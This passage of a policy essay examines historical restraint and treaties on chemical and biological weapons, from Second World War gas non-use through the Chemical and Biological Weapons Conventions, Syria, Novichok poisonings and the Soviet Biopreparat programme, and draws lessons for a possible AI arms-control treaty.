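The simplest explanation is that each side feared the other's gas. This fits the cases where gas was used, since Italy and Japan used it on people who had none, and the victims of the death camps could not retaliate at all. It also fits Roosevelt's promise in June 1943 that the United States would not use gas weapons "unless they are first used by our enemies". EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of a history of Allied policy, presumes that this kind of threat deterred the Axis.

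Germany's nerve agents are the best test, because only one side had them. Chemists at the German company IG Farben discovered tabun in 1936 and sarin in 1938, both far deadlier than the gases of the First World War. A German factory made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun during the war. The Allies did not grasp that it existed until they captured German shells in 1945.

Hitler asked about using it in May 1943. Otto Ambros, a chemist and director at IG Farben, told him that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too, and perhaps in larger quantities, since the basic chemistry had been in the open literature for decades. He was wrong about what the Allies had. The story depends largely on what Ambros said after the war, when he had good reason to present himself as a voice of restraint. If it is true, Germany held a large secret lead in weapons and did not use it, partly because it overestimated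 its rival. An inspector who had told each side the truth about the other's stocks would have removed one of the reasons for German restraint. (Only one of them, since the Allies could still have drenched German cities in mustard gas from the air.)

Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why the two sides did not use gas against each other in Europe in the Second World War. Rupprecht had predicted in 1915 that the enemy would retaliate with gas, and Germany still attacked with it. Price and Tannenwald also ask why governments should have feared a gas attack more than a firebombing raid. Britain and Germany both bombed cities knowing that the other could do the same.

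A country that threatens to retaliate also has to know who used gas first. In 1942, when Stalin feared a German gas attack, Churchill promised that Britain would respond to one as if Britain itself had been attacked. His military chiefs were alarmed because they could not check a Soviet claim that Germany had used gas, and a false claim could have drawn Britain into a gas war.

### Low military value

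Perhaps gas was simply not worth using. Armies had good masks by 1939, gas depends on the weather, and it slows an attacker who has to cross contaminated ground. When the war began, Germany did not have many of its latest agents in a form it could deliver, and early victories and a shortage of raw materials made gas a low priority, according to Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*

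British and German officers saw military value in gas. After trials in December 1939, British officers called it "a potential weapon of great value". The head of Germany's chemical troops thought it favoured the attacker, who could choose the time and place. Gas would probably have been very effective against Japanese soldiers in the caves of the Pacific islands, where the Americans were losing thousands of men. Masks give limited protection over a long siege.

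In July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London, Churchill asked for a cold-blooded calculation of whether using gas would help Britain. The chiefs of staff advised against it. They doubted that gas was better than the bombs they already had, though they did not claim that it did not work, and the air force did not want to give up bomb loads that it knew to be effective. Churchill was unconvinced, but complained that he could not take on "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

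### The armed services' own doctrines

*Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) examines why the chiefs preferred bombs. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro argues that armed forces hold on to an established idea of how to fight, and that this idea determines how they respond when someone breaks a restriction. British army officers remembered gas as a nuisance that brought civilian chemists into their work. German doctrine relied on fast armoured attacks, which gas would have slowed. Both armies therefore played down incidents that could have started a gas war.

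| Incident | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Jasło, Poland, 1939 | Polish defenders of a bridge used mustard gas and killed several Germans | German commanders assumed that Poland's high command had not ordered it, and stopped the foreign ministry from publicising it |
| Eastern Front, 1941 | German units reported five Soviet gas attacks; twelve soldiers had mustard wounds | The German military found too little "objective" evidence and let the matter drop |
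| Bari, Italy, 1943 | German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs | The Allies censored the news, then prepared a statement that they would use gas only in retaliation |
| Anzio, Italy | A German shell hit an Allied gas depot, and a cloud drifted towards the German lines | The German commander accepted the Allied explanation that it was an accident |

Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other, but they did bomb each other's cities. On 24 August 1940 twelve German aircraft bombed London by mistake, and the next day Britain sent about 100 bombers to Berlin. Legro argues that Britain escalated because the Royal Air Force believed in bombing cities, had plans for it and had been lobbying to start. The comparison with gas is useful because it involves the same countries in the same war, and fear of retaliation was present in both cases.

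The gas incidents are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. At Bari, gas caused more than 600 military casualties, and the raid and the gas together killed perhaps 1,000 civilians. But the gas was the Allies' own, so they had no obvious German offence to avenge, and they had good reason to hide a cargo that Germany could have taken as a sign of an imminent attack. The Anzio story comes from one British official's later recollection. In several cases, officers hushed up incidents because they feared starting a gas war, so the effects of doctrine and fear of retaliation are hard to separate.

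Legro's account of Germany also seems weaker after 1943, when the German army was retreating and contaminated ground would have hindered the Allies more than the Germans. German forces still did not use gas. In the last months of the war, they gave their gas stocks priority on scarce transport to avoid any incident that could give the Allies a pretext for using gas. This caution suggests that fear restrained Germany more than a preference for tanks did.

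### A moral taboo

Price and Tannenwald accept that fear and military unreadiness mattered, but say that both need explaining. They argue that decades of condemnation had marked gas as a weapon that decent states should not use, which kept armies from treating it as ordinary equipment. The American record partly supports this. Although the Senate had not approved the Protocol, presidents kept to it, and the military obtained no toxins between 1922 and 1937, according to *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare*.

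The Pacific war supports them too. American troops burned Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some on the Allied side considered gas illegitimate for the same task, as Legro remarks. Neither humanity nor military value explains that distinction. Price and Tannenwald go too far in saying there was no threat of retaliation, since Japan had gas and was using it in China, but by 1945 Japan's gas could do little harm to the United States. But the taboo was not very strong. In May 1945 General George Marshall, the American army chief of staff, raised the possibility of using gas against the last Japanese strongholds.

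The moral explanation is much weaker for Germany. Its government built gas chambers, so abhorrence of gas cannot explain why it did not use gas against Allied soldiers. Individual officers may have found gas abhorrent, though many accepted far worse. Italy's excuse about civilised nations also shows how easily a state could decide that the taboo did not apply to a particular enemy.

In an interview on BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price describes a taboo that hardened over the twentieth century as people grew accustomed to gas not being used. This suggests that the taboo was still young in 1939–45, and that it was more a result of the restraint in those years than a cause of it.

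### How much depended on a treaty

Fear of retaliation and doubts about the military value of gas would have discouraged its use even without a treaty. The United States and Japan, neither of which had ratified the Protocol, fought each other for almost four years with hardly any gas. The threat of retaliation also depended on gas stockpiles, which the Protocol left legal.

The armed services' gas doctrines came mostly from their experience of the First World War, though Price and Tannenwald may be right that the ban also kept gas programmes small. Their explanation, a taboo against gas, depends more on treaties than the others do. The 1899 declaration failed completely in war, but it let the negotiators of 1922 and 1925 present their bans as repeating an accepted rule. Price and Tannenwald doubt that they would have agreed on a ban otherwise.

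The gas ban can be compared with a 1936 protocol on submarines, which Germany had accepted. It forbade submarines to sink merchant ships without first getting the crew and passengers to safety. A German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning on the day Britain declared war, and unrestricted attacks soon followed. The protocol did not restrain the German navy, which had built its strategy around sinking merchant ships.

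The Geneva Protocol probably helped by giving both sides a simple rule. "No gas" is easier to recognise and keep than "only a little gas" or "gas only against soldiers", and in 1939 Britain and Germany could reaffirm an existing promise instead of negotiating one during a war. But Europe would probably have avoided a gas war even without the Protocol, as long as both sides had gas and believed the other would use it.

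## The Chemical Weapons Convention: how rivals agreed to destroy a whole class of weapons

The Geneva Protocol allowed countries to keep chemical weapons, and after 1945 the superpowers made far more of them. The United States and Russia later declared almost 70,000 tonnes, much of it nerve agent. The CWC of 1993 required both countries to destroy all of it while foreign inspectors watched. It also covers the civilian chemical industry, which makes it the closest precedent for a treaty on a dual-use technology such as AI.

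States had banned biological weapons in 1972 with a short treaty that has no inspections. Western governments would not accept such a simple treaty for chemical weapons. As Bernauer (1990) explains in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, armies had repeatedly used these weapons and thought them more valuable than biological ones, whose effect on a battlefield seemed unpredictable. The Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva, made little progress on a chemical ban until it set up a special group in 1980.

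### The Iran–Iraq War and the Australia Group

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. It reportedly first used gas the next year, and from 1984 it used mustard gas and a nerve agent, probably tabun, on a large scale to halt Iranian offensives. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol. Iran, like Ethiopia in 1935, had no gas to retaliate with.

UN experts confirmed in 1984 that someone had used gas, but did not name Iraq. Later missions found more evidence of gas use, and by 1987 it clearly pointed to Iraq. Bernauer counts eight conclusive UN reports, none of which stopped the attacks. The Security Council threatened sanctions only in August 1988, six days after the ceasefire. That year Iraqi gas attacks also killed more than 5,000 Kurdish civilians in northern Iraq, according to the Arms Control Association's *Three Decades of Chemical Weapons Elimination*.

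The response was slow partly because both superpowers wanted to prevent an Iranian victory. Another reason was an earlier quarrel over "yellow rain", a toxin that the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spreading in Laos and Cambodia. UN investigators could not reach the alleged attack sites and came to no firm conclusion. Some scientists later identified the yellow spots as bee droppings. Soviet-bloc governments came to regard such UN investigations as Western propaganda, and for several years they voted against giving the UN better procedures.

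Iraq depended on foreign companies for equipment and for precursors, the ingredients of chemical agents. In 1985 the main supplier countries formed the Australia Group to block such sales. According to NTI, the group uses voluntary guidelines and a common control list. Each member licenses exports under its own law, and members tell each other about refusals so that a buyer turned down by one country can't go to another. The controls came too late to stop Iraq, which kept using gas until 1988.

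The group now has 42 member countries and the European Union, but Russia and China do not belong, so it is a precedent for suppliers acting together against third parties rather than for an agreement between rivals. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023) proposes extending the group's controls to AI models that could help people build chemical and other unconventional weapons. The article also expresses doubt that Washington can persuade Beijing to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while denying China advanced chips.

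### The American binary weapons

The United States had stopped making chemical weapons in 1969, and parts of its stock had deteriorated. In 1973 the army announced plans for binary weapons, which carry two less toxic chemicals in separate containers and mix them into a nerve agent on the way to the target. Congress refused to pay for production until June 1985, and then attached conditions, including that the Pentagon destroy its old chemical weapons by September 1994.

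Supporters of the programme argued that it would deter a Soviet gas attack and push Moscow to accept inspections. In 1984 the United States had put forward a draft treaty with mandatory challenge inspections, according to *Genesis and Historical Development*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. These inspections would let any member demand a visit to a suspected site in another member's territory. The Soviet Union resisted them at first but accepted them in August 1987. American workers assembled the first binary shells that December.

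Congress had approved the money two years before the Soviet concession, which fits the bargaining-chip theory. But Moscow was also accepting inspections in nuclear talks at the time of the concession, and it said in 1987 that the binary programme would not change its approach to chemical disarmament. Bernauer, writing in December 1989, thought the programme had had only a limited effect on the negotiations.

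President George H. W. Bush eventually traded the programme away. At the Malta summit in December 1989 he reportedly offered to stop production once a treaty was in force, if the Soviet Union accepted his plan for deep cuts. By then he was not giving up much. The shells were behind schedule, a planned bomb had technical problems, and in 1990 two American chemical companies refused to sell the army an ingredient it needed.

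On 1 June 1990 Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an accord to stop making chemical weapons and to cut each side's stock to 5,000 tonnes by the end of 2002. The accord never entered into force, but it committed the two largest owners to destroying weapons before the other countries had finished negotiating the Convention.

Countries with small arsenals or none worried about the ten years in which stocks would shrink. France proposed letting every member hold 1,000–2,000 tonnes until the last two years, and even make new weapons to reach that level. Most other delegations objected that this would spread the weapons the treaty was meant to abolish, and President Mitterrand withdrew the idea in September 1988. Bush wanted to keep 2% of the American stock until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined. The final treaty instead required each owner to destroy 1% of its main stock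 within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and everything within ten. This schedule meant that neither superpower had to disarm long before the other.

### How much the rivals agreed while they were still rivals

| Date | Step | Relations between Washington and Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| April 1984 | The United States proposes mandatory challenge inspections | Hostile |
| August 1987 | The Soviet Union accepts them | Improving, with a nuclear missile treaty four months away |
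| June 1990 | Bush and Gorbachev sign the destruction accord | Friendly, though both countries still have huge arsenals |
| May 1991 | Bush gives up the 2% reserve and the right to retaliate with gas | Friendly, seven months before the Soviet Union dissolves |
| September 1992 | The Conference on Disarmament adopts the treaty text | The Soviet Union no longer exists |
| January 1993 | 130 states sign in Paris | Russia seeks Western aid |
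| April 1997 | The treaty enters into force | Russia has signed but not yet ratified |

The main ideas of the treaty therefore date from the Cold War. The superpowers agreed on the hardest one, inspections on demand, while each still had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at the other. But they agreed on very little while relations were at their worst, and neither was bound to destroy anything until the rivalry was over. The United States then helped to pay for one of Russia's destruction plants, which would have been hard to imagine in 1984. The CWC is good evidence that rivals can do years of useful technical work on a ban, but much weaker evidence that they can conclude one in the middle of an arms race.

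Even after the Cold War, American opponents of the treaty used a version of the race argument, warning that Russia and hostile smaller states would cheat while the United States disarmed. Supporters pointed out that the 1985 law already required the United States to destroy its old stock, so staying out would mean disarming without the right to inspect anyone else. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect.

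The chemical industry also wanted the treaty. Companies joined the negotiations from 1986, hosted trial inspections and helped to write the rules on trade secrets. The American trade association told senators that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports, because the treaty restricts trade with non-members. Chemical companies earned almost nothing from weapons, so for them the ban mostly meant paperwork and inspections. A ban on the most capable AI models would take away their developers' main product, so those companies would probably be much less helpful.

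### A ban by purpose

The CWC defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. The negotiators could not simply list the forbidden substances, because industry needs many of the chemicals that can kill people, and a chemist can often alter a listed molecule slightly to produce an unlisted one. Under the treaty, every toxic chemical and precursor counts as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only as long as the types and quantities fit the permitted purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against gas and domestic law enforcement.

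The treaty defines chemical weapons by their intended use, so it covers poisons that are not on any of its lists, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Chlorine, for example, is unlisted. A water company may store tonnes of it, but a single cylinder is a chemical weapon if an army puts it on a helicopter to drop on people.

The lists, called schedules, have a different job. They tell companies what to report and inspectors where to go.

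| Schedule | Examples | Civilian use | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Almost none | At most one tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol | Small-scale | Declaration above 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical; inspection above ten times that amount |
| 3 | Phosgene, triethanolamine | Large-scale | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year; inspection above 200 tonnes |

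Governments must also declare factories that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, since many of these factories could switch to making weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, receives the declarations and carries out the inspections.

### One chemical under the rules

Thiodiglycol is an ink solvent and a precursor of mustard gas. Suppose a company makes 50 tonnes a year for ink manufacturers. Thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2, with a declaration threshold of one tonne, so the company must report its output to its own government. Each year the government sends the OPCW these figures and the company's plans for the next year.

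Fifty tonnes is also above the ten-tonne threshold for inspection, so the OPCW can send inspectors to the plant with 48 hours' notice, for up to four days and no more than twice a year. They compare the company's records with its declarations, take samples if necessary, and look for signs that anyone is making a Schedule 1 chemical or that thiodiglycol has gone missing. The company can sell to ink makers in other member states, but not to those in countries outside the treaty.

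Suppose an army quietly takes half a tonne of the chemical to make mustard gas. That amount is below the declaration threshold, so nobody has to report it, but it is still a chemical weapon because of what the army intends to do with it. Routine inspections could easily miss it. Under the general purpose criterion, the ban covers far more than routine inspections do, because inspectors can measure quantities much more easily than intentions.

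In 2025 OPCW inspectors made 200 industry visits in 39 countries, according to the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Only 59 were to plants handling chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3, while 130 were to other factories that could be converted to make chemical weapons.

### Why nobody has used a challenge inspection

Challenge inspections are meant to fill this gap. A member can request one at any site in another member state, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Otherwise, the inspectors fly in, secure the exits and negotiate how much they may see. Under a compromise known as managed access, the host can cover equipment and remove sensitive papers, but it must let the inspectors in within 108 hours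 of their arrival in the country.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one has to name a site, which may expose its spies. The accused state can keep inspectors out for up to four and a half days. If it cleans up in that time, the inspectors will find nothing and it will claim that they have cleared it. It can also demand an inspection in return. For these reasons governments have preferred public accusations and private questions. The United States has accused both Russia and Iran of breaking the CWC for years without requesting a challenge inspection in either country.

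The superpowers argued about this inspection procedure for most of the 1980s, but in almost thirty years governments have been too cautious to request a single inspection. After so long, the threat of one may still deter some cheating, but probably not much.

### Destruction, late but almost complete

The treaty has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified. UNODA's *Chemical Weapons* estimates that about 25 states were developing chemical arsenals in the 1970s and 1980s, and some of those states are now members.

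Eight members declared stocks totalling about 72,000 tonnes, of which Russia had about 40,000 and the United States about 28,000. The treaty's deadline was April 2007, with a possible extension to April 2012, and both countries missed both dates. Russia finished in September 2017. The United States finished on 7 July 2023, when workers in Kentucky destroyed the last weapon, a rocket filled with sarin. In 1988 the Pentagon had expected to finish by 1997 for $2.7 billion, but the work cost roughly $40 billion.

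The delays came mostly from safety rules, local opposition to incinerators and, in Russia, a lack of money. There is little sign that either country held on to its declared stock for military reasons. Inspectors monitored the destruction throughout. By the OPCW's fourteenth year, the arms control specialist Walker counted more than 4,000 inspections at 195 weapons-related sites and over 1,100 industrial ones.

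India and South Korea, two of the smaller owners, are more relevant to the argument about arms races. India declared a stock of mustard gas in 1997, five years after telling Pakistan that it had no chemical weapons, and destroyed it by 2009. South Korea destroyed its stock by 2008, though it has never publicly acknowledged having one. North Korea remains outside the treaty, and the South Korean government believes it has thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons. South Korea could give up a weapon that its enemy kept because it had a strong conventional army and a nuclear-armed ally in the United States.

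Chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China in 1945 are a separate case. By January 2026, Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 items found so far, and the OPCW will not consider the destruction of chemical weapons complete until the rest are gone.

### Syria: weapons hidden from the inspectors

Syria joined in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed more than 1,000 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It gave in to American and Russian pressure to avert air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). It then declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which foreign ships carried away for destruction. But President Bashar al-Assad's government had kept some weapons, and its forces continued to use sarin and chlorine.

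Russia protected Assad in 2017 by vetoing the renewal of a UN team that had blamed his forces for several attacks. CWC members got around the veto in 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW name those responsible for attacks in Syria. In 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. They imposed no heavier penalty through the treaty, because serious measures would have to go through the UN Security Council.

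The OPCW's investigators have issued five reports on seven incidents. They blamed the Syrian air force in four reports and the jihadist group Islamic State in one. In the fifth report, from January 2026, they found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian helicopter had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

Inspectors have learned much more since rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. More than 100 sites may have been part of his programme, and by March 2026 the OPCW had visited 20 of them. It had resolved only 7 of the 26 problems it had found in Syria's declarations since 2014. Although the new government was cooperating, when inspectors went to a base near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders, they learned that someone had removed them a month earlier and that a scrapyard had reportedly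 destroyed them.

In June 2026 the new government added sites, materials and munitions to Assad's declaration. The Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July, on a proposal co-sponsored by 66 states (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights*, 2026). The Syrian Network for Human Rights objected that Syria had not fully met the condition set in 2021, since 19 problems were still open ten days before the decision. Syria has nevertheless begun to destroy what it found. By September it had eliminated at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). A first chemical missile followed in November, according to the state news agency (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

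The inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration for ten years and were right, but they could not search the country until its government fell. An AI treaty with equally good inspectors would have the same problem if the violator were a great power or protected by one.

### Russia: poisonings and tear gas

In March 2018 two Russian military intelligence officers tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former colleague who had spied for Britain, in the English city of Salisbury. They used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had secretly developed while their diplomats negotiated the CWC. Skripal survived, but the poison killed Dawn Sturgess, a local woman whose partner had found a discarded bottle of it. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the substance. Russia, which had never declared a Novichok programme, denied involvement.

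Novichoks were not on the schedules, although using them was already illegal under the general purpose criterion. Members added several groups of them to Schedule 1 in 2019, the first time they had changed the lists. A year later someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was not listed. He recovered, but died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. The head of the OPCW replied that killing a person with any toxic chemical breaks the CWC, whatever its source.

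Russia's war in Ukraine has brought chemicals back to the battlefield, though mostly milder ones. The CWC allows police to use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare, partly because soldiers being gassed cannot tell whether the gas is lethal. On three visits to Ukraine, the OPCW confirmed that battlefield samples contained CS, a common tear gas. Ukraine says Russia has carried out more than 14,000 chemical attacks. In 2024, the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. Russia denies the charges and accuses Ukraine of similar attacks.

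The OPCW has the power to name culprits only in Syria. Its member states would have to agree to extend that power to Ukraine, so Ukraine has had to investigate for itself, with technical help. In November 2026 it published a 79-page report blaming Russian troops for a tear-gas attack in September 2024. The OPCW considered that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026). Russia's envoy claimed that the report relied on a fabricated Telegram post. Officials from 34 countries and the European Union then called on Russia to stop (Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia*, 2026).

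Russia keeps its vote in the OPCW, where its main penalty has been losing elections. In November 2026 it received 46 votes and failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, according to UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026). Western countries have also imposed sanctions, but none of this has stopped the reported attacks.

### A strong norm or an unwanted weapon

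Sceptics can argue that the great powers gave up gas because they no longer needed it. The Arms Control Association notes that much of the old stock was leaking and corroding, and that most of its launch systems were gone. Nuclear weapons could deter a gas attack, and precise conventional weapons could do most of what a general might have wanted from gas. The violations fit this view fairly well, because states have broken the ban where chemicals were still useful. Assad's forces used chlorine, a heavy gas that sinks, against rebels and civilians who were in tunnels and cellars without masks. Russian troops use tear gas to drive enemy soldiers out of trenches and shoot them.

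Giving up chemical weapons was a harder decision than the sceptics suggest. The United States was assembling new nerve-agent shells in 1987, and the Soviet Union was still developing Novichoks, so parts of both armed forces clearly wanted better chemical weapons. South Korea and India might also have found some use for theirs. The treaty also changed what a violator could get away with. Before the treaty, Iraq used gas for years and sometimes admitted it, whereas Assad and Russia have always denied using chemical weapons. Russia has fought a huge war in Ukraine for almost five years and has had a motive to use nerve agents to break through trenches, but there is no good evidence that it has used them there. Fear of a Western response may explain this just as well as respect for the ban does, though the ban is one reason to expect such a response.

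The superpowers could probably agree to the CWC because gas had little military value, and the treaty helps explain why so few countries have returned to gas since. The first point matters more for AI, because chemical weapons were losing their military value by the time governments banned them, whereas the United States and China both expect AI to become more valuable every year. The CWC is a good model for how to define a ban and inspect a civilian industry, but its negotiators never had to persuade a great power to give up something it thought might win the next war.

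## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspections that one side secretly broke

States banned biological weapons two decades before chemical ones, partly because the United States had already given them up. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the country would stop developing biological weapons and destroy its stocks, keeping only defensive work such as vaccines. The Pentagon had insisted that the United States needed the weapons to match the Soviet Union, according to *Defense*, a report Time published the following week. Nixon overruled this early version of the race argument and asked Moscow for nothing in return.

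*Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts that the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had brought Nixon's government heavy criticism at home and abroad. Giving up germ weapons was an easy way to answer some of it. Officials also saw little need for these weapons when nuclear weapons could deter a germ attack. But secret American trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a massive scale. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that planners feared poorer countries would build them as a cheap counter to the American nuclear arsenal, and that Nixon wanted those countries to think the weapons were not worth the effort.

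Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together, but it dropped that condition in 1971 and then settled the final text with the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975.

### What the treaty bans, and why it has no inspectors

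Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban also covers equipment for delivering them as weapons. Like the later CWC, the treaty defines what it bans by purpose. It leaves use in war to the Geneva Protocol and does not ban research.

The BWC set up no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told a US congressional committee that the superpowers had deleted a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification from the British draft. The loss of the verification provisions was probably smaller than it sounds, because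 Britain had conceded in 1968 that verification in the usual sense was not possible for germ weapons, and its draft mainly offered a way to investigate complaints.

Inspection was difficult because the same equipment can grow germs for a vaccine or for a bomb. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) reports that early proposals even considered restrictions on breweries. The Soviet Union also opposed foreign inspections, and did not accept on-demand inspections for chemical weapons until 1987. Washington had little reason to insist on inspections in 1972, since it was destroying its own biological weapons anyway and thought they had little value. The Soviet Union would probably not have signed a treaty with strong inspections.

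### Biopreparat and the secret programme

At the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty was ready to sign, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union had worked on such weapons since 1928. The new programme would use genetic engineering, which was just emerging in the West, to make germs deadlier, hardier or resistant to antibiotics.

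Biopreparat, a new organisation that officially made civilian medical products, did much of the work. The ministries of defence, health and agriculture ran the other parts of the programme. Leitenberg counts 40–50 research, development and production facilities, and a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. The programme involved 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the history by Leitenberg and the biologist Raymond Zilinskas.

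Seven or eight of the plants stood ready for wartime and could have begun making thousands of tonnes of germ agents within a year of an order from Moscow. By 1990 the military had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them. The advanced genetics work contributed less than planned, and the stockpiles of 1990 still held only unmodified strains. The delivery systems were bombs and spray tanks for medium bombers, which could reach Europe and China but no part of the United States except Alaska. Leitenberg found no evidence for reports that the Soviet Union had put germs on intercontinental missiles.

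The Soviet programme was more secret than the nuclear one because it was illegal. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) notes that very few people even on the military's General Staff knew of the plans.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, exposing the secret weapons work. Workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replaced it. The machines ran for several hours without it, and the wind carried spores over part of the city and six villages. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses put the death toll at about 105. The true number is uncertain because the KGB, the Soviet security service, reportedly destroyed most of the hospital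 records.

The Soviet government blamed meat from infected animals. This could have been true, since anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people can catch it by eating infected meat. The United States said in 1980 that it suspected a weapons accident, but could not prove it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon to give up germ weapons, thought the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union fell, he led a team to the city and disproved that explanation by showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

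The leak did not end the programme. The military closed the production line in Sverdlovsk and moved the work to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan.

### How the truth came out

Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its main research institutes, who defected to Britain in October 1989. The next March, Britain and the United States privately asked Moscow to shut the programme down. Their leaders and diplomats raised it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied it existed, although Soviet records prove he knew. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal documents in which the leadership debated how to keep up the deception.

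Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted the violation in 1992 and promised to end it, but he left the same military officials in charge. That September, Russia agreed to let American and British experts into its military laboratories, but its negotiators then stalled until the talks collapsed in 1996. Western aid opened the Biopreparat and agricultural sites and converted them to civilian work. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Under Vladimir Putin, officials have gone back to saying that the programme was purely defensive.

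Russia faced almost no consequences for any of this. Gorbachev was negotiating cuts in nuclear and conventional arms at the time, and his Western partners had more to lose than he did from a public dispute over biological weapons.

### Why the Soviet Union cheated

The records of the 1971 decision are still classified. Historians depend mostly on scientists who worked in the programme, none of whom took part in the decision.

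According to Zilinskas, the programme was doing so badly in the late 1960s that the military considered closing it. It survived because two men wanted to expand it. General Yefim Smirnov ran the programme, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant and ambitious chemist, advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Soviet biology was far behind the West's because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up, and he reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten medicines but would pay for one weapon. He seems to have told the leadership that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering to create new germs, and that the Soviet Union had to match it.

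The KGB justified the Soviet program by invoking an arms race that the United States had already left. Former scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they all had to attend KGB briefings, where they heard that the Americans were still making germ weapons and that the Soviet Union must do the same. The briefers usually claimed that Washington had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. Some thought this was crude propaganda, but many officers probably believed it.

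The United States had helped spread this idea. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they had a double agent report that the germ programme was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA found out about the operation only in early 1971, and it stopped by the middle of that year.

It is unclear how much damage the American deception did. Leitenberg concluded in 2014, after interviews with former officials and scientists, that it had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He and Zilinskas had written in their 2012 book that it may have caused the "massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax programme (quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). Both could be true, because anthrax was only part of the programme. Leitenberg also points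 out that the Central Committee papers he obtained never mention the deception, but they begin in 1986, so they are weak evidence of what leaders believed fifteen years earlier.

The Soviet Union probably had reasons beyond fear of American cheating. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had closed. He also quotes a 1971 remark to the Politburo, attributed to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, that the country would take Western credits and technology for now while continuing "massive military programs". Many of the Soviet scientists expected their weapons to be used against China, a threat the United States could not have removed.

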